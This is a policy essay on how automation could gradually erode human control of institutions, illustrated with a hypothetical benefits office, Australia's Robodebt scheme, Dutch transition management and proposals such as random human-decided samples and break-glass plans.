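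Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to replace people's lost wages with a universal income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. They suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of some of them, and developing AI systems to represent people's interests. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan to stop the process. Where keeping people involved is a disadvantage, companies and countries have a reason to evade any rule that requires it.

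### Would people really let it happen?

Most people would object to losing control of their society and could vote for governments that promised to prevent it. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that no single decision would look like giving up control. A minister who refused to automate would face higher costs and a stronger neighbouring country, and the public would get worse services for a benefit it could not see.

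Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will stop being needed. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, and they consider the erosion of institutions extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a company that keeps people in charge can compete with one that doesn't. Software companies have kept their engineers, but this is weak evidence because their AI still needed close supervision.

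People can also matter politically without working. Retired people in rich countries receive far more from the state than they produce, and politicians court them because they vote. But the governments of those countries still depend on younger people's work. Norway is a democracy with enormous oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its people heavily. Both examples suggest that strong institutions can survive when governments depend less on their citizens' work, but they are limited evidence of what would happen if governments didn't depend on it at all.

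Owning shares might protect people who no longer earn wages. As a counterexample, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began and lost its power to entrepreneurs. But the example also offers some support for the idea that ownership protects people, since the aristocrats lost their dominance over several generations and many of their descendants remained comfortable.

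*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption needs defending, because data centres depend on working power grids, solvent customers and towns that agree to host them. A society in which most people had become poor and angry might be unable to keep building them. That would slow the process, but only after it had gone too far.

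The first four steps seem sound and describe pressures that already exist in a mild form. The last step is much less certain, because people could lose a good deal of their influence and then keep the rest. Even so, aligning each AI system with its owner's instructions would not be enough, because people as a whole could still lose influence while every system did exactly what its owner asked.

### A benefits office hands over its decisions

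A hypothetical benefits office decides 60,000 claims a year. Each claim takes two hours of work, so the office employs about 75 caseworkers. It adopts AI in four stages, each of which saves money and shortens the queue.

| Stage | Who can notice an error | Who can reverse it | What has become costly to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts the letters | The caseworker, who still reads the whole file | The caseworker, before the letter goes out | Almost nothing |
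| AI recommends a decision and a caseworker approves it | A caseworker with time to look, or a supervisor comparing results | The caseworker, who has to explain the disagreement | Staffing and targets that assume faster work |
| AI decides and staff hear appeals | A claimant who knows the rules, or a charity that advises many claimants | An appeals officer or tribunal, one case at a time | The loss of experienced caseworkers |
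| AI decides claims and appeals under rules written for it | An outside auditor with access to the records | A court or the legislature | Rules too complicated for people to apply, and records only the supplier's system can use |

At the second stage, a caseworker might spend 15 minutes on a claim instead of two hours, so ten people could do the work of 75. Officially, a human still decides every claim. But a caseworker who wants to disagree with the AI has to read the file properly, and falls behind as a result.

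The third stage changes the pattern of mistakes. If a caseworker who handles about 800 claims a year misunderstands the rule on irregular earnings and wrongly refuses 2% of them as a result, 16 people are affected. When the AI makes the same mistake, it wrongly refuses 1,200. If a tenth of these people appeal and the office has six appeals officers, each officer sees about 20 such cases a year, scattered among all the others. The officers may not realise that these cases have a common cause.

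Something like this happened in Australia without any advanced AI. In 2015 the government began automating its search for overpaid benefits, in a scheme later known as Robodebt. The system averaged people's annual income across the year, which made many people with irregular work look as though they had hidden earnings. Officials had been checking about 20,000 such cases a year, and the automated system could start that many in a week. In 2017 a member of an appeals tribunal ruled that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, so the ruling helped only the claimants concerned, and the system carried on until late 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to refund 470,000 debts. People had noticed the error early, but they could not get those in charge to stop the system.

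Our imaginary office could protect itself fairly cheaply by having caseworkers decide a random 5% of claims from scratch, without seeing the AI's answer. That would take 6,000 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs. The sample would contain around five of the wrongly refused claims every month, enough for an alert supervisor to spot the pattern. It would also catch wrongful refusals that nobody appealed. And it would keep at least four people in practice, so the office could train others if it ever had to take decisions back from the AI.

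Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues for this kind of deliberate inefficiency because people lose the ability to make decisions when they stop making them. He is much more pessimistic about ordinary appeals and transparency rules, which in his simulation delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 but do not prevent it. These dates follow from his assumptions and are not a forecast for any real office. His point that appeals need experienced people to hear them holds regardless of the dates.

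Narayanan and Kapoor warn regulators against labelling a whole field such as benefits "high-risk", because the field includes harmless tasks like turning scanned forms into text. Their warning supports attaching rules to the stages instead. The office could let AI draft letters freely. Before letting AI decide anything, it would have to set up its random sample while it still employed people who knew how to check decisions.

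### Transition management in the Netherlands

Dutch researchers tried to turn the theory of transitions into a method of government. In transition management, officials bring together companies, scientists and campaigners who want change, and the group agrees on a picture of the system it wants in a generation. The group then works backwards from that picture to several possible routes, runs small experiments along each, and revises the plan as results come in. The method suits problems that no ministry can solve by decree. The Dutch government adopted it as official policy in 2001.

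Energy was the most ambitious trial. The Ministry of Economic Affairs set up groups on subjects from gas to buildings, eventually seven in all. In 2005 it appointed a task force to lead the effort, chaired by the head of Shell in the Netherlands. Florian Kern and Adrian Smith, who studied the programme in 2008, found that established energy companies dominated it and that mainstream energy policy changed little. Renewables supplied about 4% of the energy the Dutch used in 2010, less than a third of the European average. A new government then ended the programme. Meanwhile, power companies were building three large coal plants, which opened in 2015 and 2016.

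Some of the experiments did well. Greenhouse growers learned to store summer heat underground for the winter, and their part of the programme outlasted the rest. But most of the later growth in Dutch renewable energy came from subsidies, auctions for offshore wind farms and cheap solar panels. By 2024 renewables supplied about half the country's electricity. Campaigners also won a court order that made the government cut emissions faster, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld it in 2019. The same year, parliament banned coal power from 2030, when the new plants would be less than sixteen years old.

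So the method was good at finding promising ideas but bad at displacing existing practices. AI policy could easily repeat this. A government might invite AI companies to help plan the transition and fund excellent trials of human oversight in a few hospitals, while ordinary contracts elsewhere quietly removed it. The trials would matter only if someone with authority then changed the rules for everyone.

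### Governing AI as a regime

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 27 October 2026) applies transition theory to AI as a whole. Herrera describes a chain in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capability possible, and capability may lead to productivity. Hopes of future productivity then attract more finance. He stresses the danger of "structural misalignment", in which these parts move at different speeds. For example, investors might pay for data centres faster than anyone finds profitable uses for them, then press companies to automate work to justify the expense.

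He argues that governments should influence every link instead of waiting to regulate the finished product. To do this, they must be able to observe what is happening, understand how one part of it affects another, change its direction, and revise their methods as it develops. He uses Spain and Chile to illustrate the position of countries that depend on AI they did not build.

Including finance improves on most accounts of AI oversight, because a regulator who examined only Anthropic's models would miss how its spending commitments press it to expand. Herrera's four abilities are also a useful checklist for a small institution. The benefits office, for example, can observe errors through its random sample, but it can change direction only if its contract lets it leave the supplier and take its records.

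The idea of a single AI regime is harder to defend. Scholars can compare a transport regime with the alternatives developing in niches, but AI serves so many needs that it is unclear what would count as outside the regime or what might replace it. Herrera says that his framework is conceptual and that his equations are not for estimation, so a government cannot use it to determine how large a gap between investment and productivity is dangerous, or which ministry should respond. Even the Dutch programme, which had a ministry in charge, changed little of what the energy companies did.

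### Smith's doubts about the explosion debate

Smith writes that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is close and whether companies should slow down because of it. He doubts that an intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. He expects AI to become overwhelmingly capable by 2040 even without one, and if it does, proving that an explosion is unlikely would not make anyone safe.

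Smith's greatest fear, the use of AI to create deadly pathogens, does not require an intelligence explosion. In *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), he calls this use of AI the most pressing issue facing humanity. Viruses that kill people now do so by accident, but someone with AI's help might design one to kill. A model that could help with this would be dangerous even if it never contributed a line of code to its successor. Naam has argued that an intelligence explosion is far off, yet he joined Smith to discuss what to do about this threat.

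Much of the defence against AI-assisted biological attacks lies outside AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. They want firms that make custom DNA to screen orders, and experts to test the screening by trying to get around it. These measures would also help against attackers who didn't use AI.

Smith is right that the debate about an explosion can distract people from dangers that don't depend on one. But DNA companies would still probably do better with ten years to improve their screening than with one year.

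### If AI moves faster than institutions

A government can easily take three years to write a rule and bring it into force. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. A rule that listed the tests a model must pass would be badly out of date by the time it took effect.

Some rules do not become outdated this quickly. The principle the tribunal relied on in the Air Canada case would apply equally to a far better chatbot. A duty to compensate people for wrongful decisions, or to let them appeal to a person, also applies however capable the system is. Slow adoption gives distributed oversight some protection too, because an AI system cannot refuse anyone's benefits until a benefits office has installed it, and the people who install it can insist on checks first.

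That protection fails against attackers because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, someone who wants to cause harm does not have to reorganise a company or satisfy a regulator. Their strategy of resilience also needs legislators to fund it, agencies to cooperate and someone to warn local institutions quickly, and they say the American federal government is not known for being good at any of this.

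When there are many overseers, some will keep working when others fail. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* observes that American AI policy has assumed the executive branch will provide expertise and enforcement. It compares good policy to an aircraft that can land after losing an engine. After President Trump revoked the federal reporting rule, courts could still hear lawsuits and insurers could raise their prices.

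Local checks can also find a fault in a shared model too late. The benefits office might need two months to recognise a pattern in its sample. If its supplier replaces the model every two months, the office will understand each fault at about the time the model is replaced, and thousands of other offices may already have made the same mistake. The office could ask the supplier to keep old versions and to warn every customer when one customer finds a problem. Neither is technically difficult, but a single office has little power to insist on them.

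The approach is weakest inside the AI companies. Narayanan argues that people can remain in control without checking every task, provided they are involved at enough points in the overall process. He accepts that fully autonomous self-improvement could undermine that control. A hospital or a county court cannot intervene in an AI company's research, and may not learn that the research has gone wrong until it receives the next model.

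Institutions can prepare for a warning even if they cannot produce one. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a RAND strategy that includes "break-glass" plans, written in advance for use in a crisis. A hospital's plan might name who can switch off its AI, which work must continue by hand and how many staff that would take. A hospital that has practised working without AI for a day could switch the system off within hours of a warning. Without that practice, its managers might have to keep using a system they no longer trusted, because too few of their staff remembered how to work without it.
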